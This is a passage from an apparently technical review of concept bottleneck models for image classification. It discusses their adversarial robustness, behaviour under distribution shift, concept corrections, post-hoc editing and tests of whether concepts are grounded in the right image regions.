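Hybrid training also increases some errors. The share of birds assigned to the wrong species rose from 21 to 28 percent, and concept errors rose from 11 to 18 percent. The error in the knee grade rose from 0.40 to 0.45, though the network predicted the signs slightly more accurately. Sinha and colleagues call the errors with and without the defence similar, but on birds the difference is one more misidentified photograph in every 14. Some loss is to be expected, because an encoder that stops using fragile cues also loses the information they carry.

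The inner loop of adversarial training finds a harmful change to the input, but it may not be the worst one, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness either. It also tends not to protect against kinds of attack that were absent from training.

### Evidence that bottlenecks help

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) give that last caution in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, but they are otherwise much more optimistic. They found that bottleneck models, especially sequential ones, stayed more accurate under attack than standard networks.

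Their theoretical case for this is weak. They measure vulnerability by the gradient, the rate at which the answer changes with the input. For a bottleneck model, this is the encoder's rate times the predictor's, and they argue that the product must be smaller than a standard network's rate because the encoder discards irrelevant variation. But the concept loss doesn't force the encoder to discard it, as the 10,000-pixel score illustrates. They also measure the information that the bottleneck filters out as H(y | x, c) − H(y | x). If the concept values c are computed from x, they add no information about y beyond what x provides, so this quantity is always zero.

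The experiments are more persuasive. Rasheed and colleagues used three standard attacks and assumed that the attacker knows everything about the model. The test may be less severe than that assumption suggests, because all three attacks follow the gradient and can fail when it is nearly zero at the starting point, even if the answer changes a little further away. The gradient is nearly zero when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, so a model that passes such probabilities to its predictor can appear more robust than it is. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable but Fragile* that the advantage appeared under weak to moderate attacks.

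Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, also report that interpretable networks are more robust. Their method uses no concept labels. It trains a network one layer at a time, shows a user what each unit responds to, keeps the units the user finds meaningful, and retrains the rest. The comparison includes an ordinary network and one trained only to keep its features sparse, meaning mostly close to zero. These are the accuracies on handwritten digits under a standard attack:

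| Change allowed | Ordinary network | Sparse network | User-chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 0.1 | 71.2% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| 0.2 | 26.5% | 35.5% | 39.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 5.1% | 6.1% |

The network with user-chosen features did best at every perturbation budget, but the sparse network, which no user had inspected, showed most of the same advantage. At the largest budget, the accuracy of the network with user-chosen features was below the 10 percent expected from random guessing. On coloured digits, the gain at a budget of 0.1 was large, from 8.8 to 32.1 percent accuracy, but at 0.2 all three networks were below 4 percent.

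Pan and Zhang tried a second attack, and the same network kept 50.3 percent accuracy on plain digits at a budget of 0.3. Someone who ran only that attack would have thought the network fairly robust.

Knab and colleagues judge that concept bottleneck models are not inherently less robust than other models, and that their vulnerability to adversarial inputs comes largely from the existing network that designers use as the encoder. That seems right, because training on concept labels doesn't make an encoder fragile, though it is unlikely to fix one that already was.

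### What the 2026 comparison found

Zhang and colleagues think earlier studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. Rasheed and colleagues checked whether an attack changed the model's answer, whereas Sinha and colleagues checked whether it changed the predicted concepts. An attack can easily change the concepts without changing the answer.

The bottleneck model and the standard one shared the same underlying network. To compare models on equal terms, the study used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. This made it possible to test whether a classifier changed its answer after a small change to the code or after a named concept in the generator, such as wing colour, was switched.

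On generated birds, the bottleneck model changed its answer slightly more often than the standard network in every test. The rates were 31.4 percent versus 27.1 percent with the smallest nudge, and 45.0 percent versus 42.7 percent with one switched concept. Only the difference with five switched concepts was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On a second dataset with ten easily distinguished classes, small changes almost never affected either model.

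These changes were random. When Zhang and colleagues searched for harmful changes, the bottleneck model was more robust to changes to the code but less robust to switched concepts. So a bottleneck can filter out some kinds of variation while giving an attacker a new target.

The size of the bird figures should be interpreted with care, because a new answer was not necessarily a mistake. A larger change to the code altered about two of the generator's 15 concepts on average, so the picture may really have shown a different-looking bird. Zhang and colleagues also built their bottleneck onto an already trained network, and they warn that their results can't replace tests on small pixel changes.

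### Certified bounds

Attacks can only show that a model is fragile, since a failed attack leaves open whether a better one would succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size has any effect. Zhang and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. If the leading answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no change shorter than

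R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.128. Because R limits the overall length of the change, spreading it evenly over 10,000 pixels allows only about 0.0013 each, much less than the 0.01 in the earlier attack.

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to the generator's code and certified the answers but not the concept values. On birds, the standard network generally had the larger certified radius. The same method could also certify a concept, because the theorem holds for any classifier and deciding whether a beak is yellow is a classification. If all of a model's concepts were certified up to some radius R, and the predictor received only the hard votes, the answer would also be certified up to R.

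Such a certificate would apply to the majority vote, not to the original encoder. It also would not show whether the output matches the concept's meaning, since an encoder that outputs "yellow beak" whenever it detects a lake could still receive a strong certificate.

### The stability term in self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining network of 2018, which can do without concept labels, does include stability in its training loss. It computes features hⱼ(x) and, for each one, a weight θⱼ(x) that can differ from input to input. The output is F(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ(x) hⱼ(x). The weights serve as the explanation, because they show how much each feature counts for this particular input, and an explanation that changed completely between two nearly identical pictures would be of little use. So training adds the penalty

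‖∇F(x) − Σⱼ θⱼ(x) ∇hⱼ(x)‖

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. The first term is how the output really responds to a small change. The second is how it would respond if the weights stayed fixed.

The penalty term stabilises explanations but does not protect accuracy. With a single feature, the difference between the two terms is h(x)∇θ(x), which is zero whenever the weight is constant, however steeply the feature changes. For example, if the 10,000-pixel score is the only feature and has a constant weight of 1, the penalty is zero and the explanation is perfectly stable, but a change of 0.01 per pixel still moves the output from 0.8 to −0.2.

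Penalising how steeply the features change with the input would come closer to what robustness requires, but a network could lower the penalty without becoming robust. In the example, halving every weight halves the effect of the attack to 0.5, but it also halves the score to 0.4, so the attack still succeeds. To withstand it, the encoder would have to use a cue that a change of 0.01 per pixel can't erase, such as the visible colour of the beak.

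## Robustness when the data change

A model can also fail without an attacker when the images it receives after deployment differ from its training images. How much concept supervision could help depends on how they differ.

If only the background is new, a familiar bird keeps all its attributes, and they still determine its species, so a bottleneck model should keep working as long as its encoder responds to the bird. If a familiar bird has one altered attribute, such as a yellow crown where its species has a blue one, the encoder should change its values for crown colour and no others. If the input is unlike anything in training, such as an X-ray full of noise, there is little reason to expect good concept predictions. But a doctor may still be able to read the X-ray, and the hope is that the doctor's corrections to the concepts will also correct the predicted grade.

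### Familiar birds in new places

The best evidence for concept supervision comes from a test by Koh and colleagues. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In the training set, each of the 200 species had its own randomly chosen kind of place, so all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test set, they shuffled which species went with which place, so the robins might all be on grassy plains.

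| Model | Species error, original photographs | Species error, swapped backgrounds | Concept error, original photographs | Concept error, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The standard network was the most accurate of the four models on the original photographs but the least accurate on swapped backgrounds, where the bottleneck models beat it by 13 to 15 percentage points. That gap is far larger than the variation between training runs.

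Koh and colleagues attribute this to species sharing concepts. Each species had one kind of background in training, but every attribute on the list belongs to at least ten species, so "yellow beak" appeared against at least ten kinds of background. That weakens the link between the concept and any one background.

An encoder could still, in principle, get every concept right from the background alone, because each kind of place appeared with only one species and the species determines all 112 labels. Since species share concepts, doing this for "yellow beak" would require learning a list of places, which is probably harder than learning to detect a beak.

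The remaining errors suggest that the encoders used it to some extent. The bottleneck models still got about half of the species wrong, and their concept errors doubled, to about eight of the 112 attributes per photograph.

Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where a bottleneck did a lot of harm. The model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in test photographs with water backgrounds swapped for land ones. Its accuracy fell from 97.8 to 32.0 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A linear classifier on the same underlying network, without a bottleneck, fell only to 54.1 percent.

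The concept list explains much of the difference. It came from a general-purpose collection and had concepts for land and water but none for birds, whereas Koh and colleagues' list described only the birds. With the general-purpose list, the predictor had little information except the background, even if the encoder recognised every concept correctly.

### A blue jay with a yellow crown

Swapping backgrounds doesn't change a bird's combination of attributes, so an encoder can do well by recognising the species and outputting its usual attributes. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 38,400 synthetic pictures, each of a bird with one attribute that its species does not have.

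Such pictures are hard to make, because an image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Bader and colleagues ran it twice in parallel from the same noise, once for a blue jay with a yellow crown and once for any bird with a yellow crown. At each step they averaged the two runs where they were similar and left them unchanged where they differed. They kept the runs close together at the start, let them diverge more as the pictures took shape, and kept only the picture of the blue jay.

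They then filtered the results heavily:

- They used only the 33 species for which a separate bird classifier recognised all 20 ordinary generated pictures.
- They considered only the 45 attributes that a model for answering questions about images could identify reliably in real photographs.
- They generated 500 pictures for each pairing of species and attribute, and the same question-answering model chose the best 50. If fewer than 50 passed, they dropped the pairing.
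- People checked 40 pictures per attribute, and the researchers removed attributes and pairings that looked wrong.

This left 768 pairings and 32 attributes, 17 of which are among the 112 that concept bottleneck models usually train on. In a separate check, volunteers picked out the new attribute 94 percent of the time, so it was plainly visible.

| Model | Accuracy on real test photographs | Detected the new attribute | Still reported the old attribute |
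|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95.9% | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint | 96.1% | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Independent, labels for each photograph | 81.6% | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Joint, labels for each photograph | 83.4% | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Concept embedding | 77.9% | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| Separate network for each concept | 78.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| People | 79.4% | 94.0% | 3.2% |

The first column covers only the attributes also tested on the synthetic pictures. People score low in that column because the labels of individual photographs often differ from the majority vote for the species.

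Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than random guessing would, but this is a poor baseline, because a model that always answered "present" would score 100 percent and one that always answered "absent" would score zero. The separate networks seem to have answered "absent" almost every time. A more telling result is that the standard bottleneck models reported the old attribute more often than the new one, even though only the new one was in the picture. These failures were not apparent from the models' high accuracy on real photographs.

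The encoders seem to use both the species and the attribute itself, in proportions that vary from model to model. An encoder that only recognised the species and predicted its usual attributes would almost never predict the new attribute, but the independent model did so 41 percent of the time. The concept embedding model predicted the new attribute more than three times as often as the old one. Bader and colleagues' conclusion that the predictions are not grounded in the target concepts is therefore slightly too strong.

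The majority vote used to produce the bird labels is a plausible cause of these errors. Training on each photograph's own labels made the models less likely to report the old attribute, but they also detected the new one less often. The photographs' own labels are much noisier, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the vote.

Vision-language models train on images and text together and can score how well a phrase fits an image. They did not learn from the bird labels. Bader and colleagues asked six of them to choose among the options for one body part, such as the possible crown colours, or "none". The models chose the new attribute 39 to 47 percent of the time, against 9 percent for random choice and 92 percent for people, and the old attribute 18 to 27 percent of the time. Even very large and varied training sets had not removed the bias toward the familiar combination.

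### Why corrections can stop helping

If the encoder fails on an unusual image, a person can still correct the concepts. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such corrections work on images that differ from the training data, mainly by adding "salt and pepper" noise, which corrupts scattered pixels.

After a user had corrected every concept, plain bottleneck models were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. Each correction replaces a concept's value with a constant such as 1, so once every value has been replaced, the noise can't affect the predictor's input.

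Correcting concepts often failed for models that pass extra information to the predictor to make up for an incomplete concept list. The paper calls this failure leakage poisoning. In a concept embedding model, for example, a correction selects the "white wings" vector over the "not white" vector, but the model computes both vectors from the image. If the image is noisy, both may be unlike the vectors the predictor was trained on.

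A small example shows how this can overrule a correct concept. Suppose a model distinguishes species A, which has a long tail, from species B, which does not. It has a concept value t for "long tail" and an unlabelled unit r, which is normally 0 for A and 1 for B. The logit for species B is

z = (2 − 4t) + (6r − 3)

For a clean photograph of an A, t is 1 and r is 0, so z is −5 and the model gives A a high probability. Suppose noise changes t to 0 and r to 0.9. A user sees the long tail and sets t back to 1. The concept part of the logit is now −2, which by itself would give B a probability of only 0.12. But the unlabelled unit adds 2.4, so z is 0.4 and the model still wrongly predicts B, with a probability of 0.60, even though the user has corrected every concept on the list.

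This is a drawback of the kind of leakage that Espinosa Zarlenga later defended as benign. Because corrections do not change the unit r, it helps on familiar images but does harm on unfamiliar ones.

The paper sets a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier given only those concepts. In the example, that classifier would always be right, since the tail determines the species.

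### Turning leakage down when the model is unsure

To meet this standard without giving up the extra information, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed MixCEM, a variant of the concept embedding model. Each concept has two fixed vectors, one for present and one for absent, which are the same for every image. The model adds to each a residual vector that it computes from the image:

vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × residual

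Here p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The model keeps 92 percent of the residual at p = 0.99, 53 percent at 0.9, and none at 0.5. This is meant to make the model rely on leaked information only when the image looks familiar, since concept predictions should become less certain on unfamiliar images, as they did in the paper's noise experiments.

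To support this, training adds a loss term that rewards predicting the answer from the true concepts and the fixed vectors alone, and it randomly drops residuals so that the predictor learns to work without them.

On clean images, MixCEM was about as accurate as the concept embedding model. With only a quarter of the bird concepts, both identified about 74 percent of species, while a plain bottleneck identified 56 percent. On noisy images, MixCEM benefited much more from corrections, and its accuracy usually stayed near or above the minimum standard. It fell below that standard on CIFAR-10 and briefly on a set of celebrity faces. The researchers attribute both shortfalls to mistakes in the concept labels. They report similar benefits with blurred, shrunken and distorted images.

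Most of MixCEM's accuracy on corrupted images comes from corrections to its concepts. On the bird task with a quarter of the concepts, corrupting 5 percent of the pixels left MixCEM with an accuracy of 29.7 percent before any corrections, which is higher than the concept embedding model's 24.1 percent but less than half of what either model achieved on clean photographs. A hospital that received noisy scans would need someone who could still read them to check the concepts on nearly every one. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that leakage may still do harm when an image is too distorted for an expert to recognise a concept.

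The method also depends on the encoder becoming less confident when the data change. The water encoder would be just as confident about a white-beaked bird on a lake as about a yellow-beaked one, so the residual would stay switched on. MixCEM did better than most similar models in the swapped-background test. But when the model had all 112 concepts and nobody corrected them, a design with only fixed vectors did better on the new backgrounds.

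### Editing the concept layer by hand

Each correction fixes only one prediction. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) tried to repair the model itself in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They take a trained network, score its internal features against a list of concepts from another source, and fit a linear predictor to those scores. The predictor's weights show how much each concept counts towards each class, and a user can remove a weight that looks wrong.

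Suppose every training picture of a table also contains a dog. The weights for "table" might be 3 for "dog", 2 for "legs" and 1 for "wood". A user who knows that dogs have nothing to do with tables sets the "dog" weight to zero. The remaining weights then add up to 3 instead of 6, which puts "table" at a disadvantage against other classes. The method therefore doubles them to restore the total.

In ten scenarios of this kind, the researchers deleted the misleading concept themselves and tested the model on pictures without it.

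| | Plain model | Model with a residual |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Concept deleted | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Deleted and rescaled | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Retrained on the new kind of picture | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Deleting and rescaling gave nearly half the benefit of retraining, without any new pictures. It helped less in the model with a residual, a second route by which the network's other features affect the answer. Deleting "dog" from the concept layer does not remove any information about dogs that the residual contains.

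In practice nobody may know which concept is misleading, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran a user study in which 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers each edited models for nine scenarios. They saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for one class and chose which to delete, without being told what had changed or how accurate the model was. On average they deleted between three and four concepts in 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0 to 71.9 percent. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4 percent, and retraining on the new kind of picture raised it to 82.4 percent. All 30 participants improved the models on average, but only eight improved them in every scenario.

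This is good evidence that people can use named weights to find faults quickly. But the accuracy figures cover only the affected class, so they do not show whether the edits reduced accuracy on other classes. The participants also knew more about machine learning than most doctors or birders do.

A larger limitation is that deleting weights repairs the predictor but not the encoder. The method works when the misleading cue has its own entry on the list, like "dog" in the weights for "table". In the water example, the entry is "yellow beak", which a careful user would keep because it is a sensible reason to predict a yellow-beaked species.

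### Adapting to new data automatically

Choi and colleagues propose an automatic repair, called CONDA, that uses new images without labels. It adjusts the model in three steps:

1. It shifts the concept directions so that the scores for each class resemble those in the training data.
2. It refits the predictor's weights.
3. It adds a few new concepts, which start without names.

All three steps need a class label for each new image, which CONDA predicts using the large pretrained network underneath the bottleneck. It makes one prediction by matching the image to the class names and another with a linear classifier trained on the original data, then uses the one with higher confidence.

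The table shows accuracy on the changed data for the post-hoc bottleneck design of Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

| Change | Matching to class names | Linear classifier | Bottleneck | Bottleneck after CONDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water and land birds, new backgrounds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0% | 60.7% |
| Cats and dogs, new surroundings | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5% | 93.7% |
| Tissue slides, other hospitals | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7% | 91.2% |
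| Ten kinds of object, image corruption | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 84.4% |

The adapted model gained 29 points on birds, but it did no better than matching each photograph to the words for the two classes (first column), which is one of the sources of its guesses. Given the true classes instead of guesses, it reached 95.4 percent. CONDA mostly raises the bottleneck's accuracy to that of the guesses, and it can also lower a better model's accuracy to that level. On the tissue slides, it reduced the accuracy of a different bottleneck design from 95.0 to 92.5 percent. On very noisy pictures of cats and dogs, where the guesses were poor, the first two steps together cut accuracy from 89.0 to 67.6 percent.

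Adaptation can also make the explanations less meaningful. Suppose all landbirds in training were on land, so they had low scores for "water". A landbird on a lake should now have a high score for "water", but the first step shifts the concept to lower that score, as if it were an error. Choi and colleagues found that using this step alone did harm on the bird data unless they held the concepts almost fixed.

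After the full procedure, land-related concepts counted in favour of "waterbird". This is the old shortcut in reverse, and it would fail again as soon as waterbirds were shown on water again, though Choi and colleagues present it as the explanations adjusting to the new data. The third step, which added five concepts, is more encouraging, because an automatic method identified three of them as feathers, wings and beak, which the original list lacked.

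### Finding the concept that failed

Defenders of concept layers can reply that when a model fails on new data, its named values at least show which part failed. For example, Yin (2026), in *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3*, used data from the Gaia space telescope to train a model that classifies stars whose brightness varies. The model first predicts 12 physical quantities, such as the period of the variation, and then predicts the type of star from them. Yin checked how well these concepts carried over to OGLE-IV, a ground-based survey.

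For each concept, Yin compared the distributions of values in the two surveys with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Three of the 12 concepts scored above 0.7. Among the worst was the strength of the periodic signal relative to noise, which depends on the telescope and the processing of its data. The period, which is a property of the star, scored below 0.2. An astronomer would learn from these scores which quantities to recalibrate before trusting the model on the new survey.

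Yin argues that a black-box model makes such a diagnosis impossible. That is true of a model that takes in raw measurements and outputs only a type of star. But astronomers can calculate most of these quantities directly from the measurements, so they could compare the two surveys without a bottleneck model. In a comparison of methods, Yin also says that a simpler classifier that takes the 12 quantities as input allows the same diagnosis. The network also predicted some of the quantities poorly on Gaia's own data, accounting for 83 percent of the variation in the period but only 33 percent of the variation in signal strength.

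The distribution of a concept can also change while the encoder still recognises it correctly. Suppose an encoder that recognises yellow beaks perfectly is used first in a region where half the birds have them, then in one where 90 percent do. The statistic for "yellow beak" is 0.4, although the encoder has made no mistakes.

The reverse case, in which the statistic misses a real failure, is more dangerous. The water encoder predicted a yellow beak for half of the training photographs and also for half of the new ones, in which beak and background were unrelated. The statistic is therefore exactly zero, although the encoder's accuracy fell from 98 to 50 percent. Bader and colleagues' altered blue jay shows the same problem in a single image. The model gave it the usual concept values for a blue jay, so nothing in the concept layer looked unusual.

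To find out which concepts have failed, someone has to compare the predicted values with the true ones on some of the new data. This is possible because each predicted value corresponds to a named concept, but someone has to label the new data first. Koh and colleagues could tell that concept errors had doubled on new backgrounds only because they had labels for those birds. If one bird in ten has an attribute, 100 new photographs contain only about ten examples of it, so a reliable check of all 112 attributes would take several hundred newly labelled photographs.

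## Why a named feature is still an unexplained feature

Labelling several hundred new photographs can show that an encoder's "yellow beak" values are often wrong, but not what in the photographs caused the errors. Correct values don't show what caused them either. Suppose a concept bottleneck model grades a knee as severe and reports a value of 0.8 for "bone spur". A doctor learns that the model counted a spur as likely and, if the predictor is simple, how much this raised the grade, but not what in the X-ray produced the 0.8. It could have been a bony outgrowth at the edge of the joint, a narrow joint space, which often accompanies spurs, or the general appearance of a worn knee.

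### Ten unexplained signs instead of one unexplained grade

Explaining a feature's value means describing how the input produces it, but a concept label specifies only what the value should be. Ten signs explain the model's grade, but the encoder that learns to produce their values is an ordinary deep network. If the path from pixels to grade in a standard network is too complicated to follow, the path from pixels to "bone spur" is probably no easier.

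Anyone who has the model can list its weights and recompute the 0.8 exactly. The feature is still unexplained because the calculation involves millions of weights, and nobody has a short description of it in terms a doctor would recognise. A linear predictor can be described that way, for example "a yellow beak adds 3 to this species' score", but there is no comparable description of how the network detects a yellow beak from the pixels.

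Under this argument, concept labels still make a model more transparent, and it is useful to know that a grade rests on spurs and not on the joint space. But the labels do not make the whole model interpretable, and people who build these models often agree. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, acknowledge that concept prediction remains a black box.

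Sinha and Zhang point out that training does not tie a concept to a particular area of the image. Researchers have therefore mostly tested where in the image a concept's value comes from, which is an easier question than how the encoder works.

### Maps of the pixels that matter

A saliency map shades each pixel by how much it affects an output. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, compared three ways of making these maps for bird concepts, using models trained jointly and independently. The simplest measures how fast the concept value changes when a pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages that measurement over noisy copies of the photograph. Integrated Gradients adds up the measurements along a path from a baseline picture, here random noise, to the photograph.

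The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird in both models, and none of the three methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". The photographs came from the training set, and both models had predicted the concepts correctly, so they seem to have predicted the correct values from the wrong parts of the image. Joint training can't be the only cause, since the independent model's encoder was never trained on species labels.

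Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that none of the concepts corresponds to anything meaningful in the image. A few example photographs without a numerical score don't support so strong a conclusion. They also trained models on knee X-rays, where the labels do more to train an encoder to use the right part of the image, but they published no maps for those models.

Saliency maps can also misrepresent the model, and Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. For example, suppose an encoder computes "yellow beak" as the larger of two numbers, b from the beak and w from the wing. If b is 1 and w is 0.9, a tiny change to the wing doesn't affect the output, so a map based on tiny changes highlights only the beak. But if a branch hides the beak and b drops to 0, the output falls only to 0.9, because the encoder then uses the wing, which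 the map didn't highlight.

### Covering part of the picture

A more direct test is to cover the beak and see whether the value changes. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, ran this kind of test on drawn squares and triangles, everyday scenes with objects such as bowls and spoons, and pictures of birds. For each concept, they blacked out either the relevant region or the region of an unrelated concept. In the bird pictures, they blacked out every pixel within 30 percent of the image's width from the centre of a body part, unless it was closer to another part.

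The table shows the average change in a concept's predicted probability.

| Pictures and model | Relevant region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Scenes, ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds, ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The first row shows that the test can identify a well-grounded encoder. If each position is equally likely to hold a square or a triangle, the output of an encoder that depends only on the shape should change by 0.5 on average when the shape disappears, whatever the encoder outputs for a blank space.

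On birds, covering the tail changed the encoder's prediction for "tail colour" hardly more than covering an unrelated part did, though covering an unrelated part should change nothing. Raman and colleagues also treat the small size of the changes as a bad sign, but that is less convincing. A typical bird attribute is absent about nine times in ten, so even an encoder that depended entirely on the relevant part, and output "absent" once it was covered, would change its prediction by only about 0.1 on average.

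A separate check on tails partly addresses this point about rare attributes. It included only values the model was at least 75 percent confident about, and even large masks changed them little. Raman and colleagues suggest that the encoder infers the tail from the body or head. Training on majority-vote labels rewards this inference, even for birds whose tails are out of view.

They also derive a limit on how inaccurate such inference has to be. Suppose s clues from other concepts each occur in at least a share β of images, and each indicates the right value with probability at least 1 − α. Then some predictor that uses only those clues has an error of at most

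α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten clues, β = 0.3 and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.05 + 0.028, or about 8 percent. The second term is the chance that no clue occurs if the clues are independent. The colours of a bird's parts are not independent, but an encoder could still plausibly predict tail colour quite accurately with the tail covered.

Masking a region with a black patch could disturb every concept at once, because the patch is unlike anything in training, though Raman and colleagues found the same pattern on birds when they filled the patch with average colours. Masking one region at a time can also miss a cue that appears twice. If b and w are both 1 in the earlier example, covering either the beak or the wing changes nothing, even though the encoder depends on the two together. The bird model was also only 67 percent accurate, lower than Koh and colleagues' model, so better encoders might do better.

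In another test, they searched for changes outside the relevant region that would change the prediction for a concept as much as possible. On the drawn shapes, where the shape at one position reveals nothing about the others, such changes moved the predictions of a seven-layer encoder, the same kind that did so well under masking, by the full range from 0 to 1. The search allowed any pixel values, including unnatural ones, although smaller changes often worked too. The test measures adversarial robustness more than what the encoder uses in ordinary pictures.

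Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models partly because the search moved these models' predictions less, by 0.724 on average. The masking results don't support that recommendation, because on shapes the concept embedding model reacted almost as much to masking the wrong region as to masking the right one.

### A score for the right place

*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a map and a mask both suggest that a "grey forehead" prediction depended little on the bird's forehead. The map highlighted the underside of the bird, and masking out the head in the photograph lowered the predicted probability only from 86.4 to 82.7 percent.

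To measure this across the bird dataset, they cropped each photograph to the bird, found the brightest point on a concept's map and drew a box of 90 by 90 pixels around it. A concept passed on a photograph if the box contained the body part named by the concept. They calculated each concept's pass rate over all the photographs that have it, and the score is the average of those rates. They tested five convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and three transformers, in which every patch of the image can use information from every other patch.

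| Model | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Original bottleneck | 18.9–26.2% | 11.7–13.7% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 34.1–46.4% | 10.7–16.2% |
| Huang and colleagues, basic version | 43.2–47.2% | 30.2–34.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, full version | 62.8–70.5% | 42.4–47.2% |

The lowest scores are about what chance would produce. If the cropped photographs were 224 pixels on each side, a common size for these networks, the box covered 16 percent of the picture. A randomly placed box would then contain a given point at most about 16 percent of the time.

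The objection to saliency maps applies to much of this table. The older models don't produce maps, so Huang and colleagues made them with a saliency method, Grad-CAM++. A low score may therefore mean that the encoder used the wrong part of the image, or that the map shows the wrong part. Huang and colleagues scored their own model on maps it computes itself, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

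One of their experiments avoids the problem by blacking out the relevant part and measuring how much the accuracy of their model's concept predictions fell. The basic and full versions were about equally accurate on intact photographs, but the full version lost much more accuracy when the part was missing, as a well-grounded encoder should. They did not run this test on the original bottleneck.

The case against the bird encoders therefore holds despite the objection to saliency maps, mainly because of the masking results. However, the evidence comes from only a few datasets, and Knab and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a standard way to measure grounding.

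### Encoders that keep track of place

In an ordinary encoder, the last layers hold a list of numbers for each position on a coarse grid over the image. The encoder averages these lists before predicting any concept, which discards information about where each number came from. Huang and colleagues suspect that this averaging is why the model predicts concepts from the wrong regions of the image.

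Their model skips it. It learns 2,000 prototypes, each a list of numbers meant to represent a part of a bird, and compares every prototype with every grid position. Each prototype's score is its best match, and each concept is a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores. To locate a concept, they average the maps of its ten most important prototypes.

The full version adds three training terms. The first keeps the similarities between grid positions in the last layer close to those in an early layer, where positions still correspond closely to places in the photograph. The second trains the grid to flip or rotate when the photograph does. The third pulls together the locations of concepts that belong to the same body part and pushes other concepts apart. None of the terms needs labels for where the parts are, but the third needs a list of which concepts share a part. The full version also identified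 species more accurately than the original bottleneck on all eight networks, by 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a grid position in a deep network may not represent the same place in the image. Each layer mixes in information from farther away, so the values at the head's position may reflect the belly. A map can therefore highlight the head while the concept depends on something else.

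An encoder that processes each patch separately avoids this. Suppose it divides a knee X-ray into four patches, scores each one for bone spurs, and reports the highest score. If the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, we know without a saliency map that the 0.8 came from the third patch. The drawback is that the encoder can't use context from other patches, and a bright bump may count as a spur only because of its position relative to the joint.

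According to a survey by Knab and colleagues, other designs tie concepts to pixels or to whole objects. An object-based encoder could separate the bird from the lake before predicting any concept, but it would then depend on the network that separates them, usually another deep network. Most models still compress the image into one unstructured list of numbers. Fewer than a fifth of the models in the survey's table keep any structure at that stage.

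People can also label the regions directly. If R is the set of pixels inside an outline of the beak, training can add the penalty

Σ_{i∉R} (∂ĉ/∂xᵢ)²

which grows when small changes outside the beak affect the value. The earlier encoder, which took the larger of b and w, would have no penalty on a photograph with b = 1 and w = 0.9, because the wing has no effect there until the beak disappears. Training on photographs with everything outside the outline replaced at random would catch more. Both methods need outlines or something close to them, and neither suits a concept such as "large bird", which has no single location.

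Even a perfect method of this kind would show only which part of the image a value comes from. The third patch of the X-ray contains thousands of pixels, and the 0.8 could depend on the shape of the bone's edge, its brightness, or a faint pattern left by one hospital's X-ray machine.

### Another layer of labels

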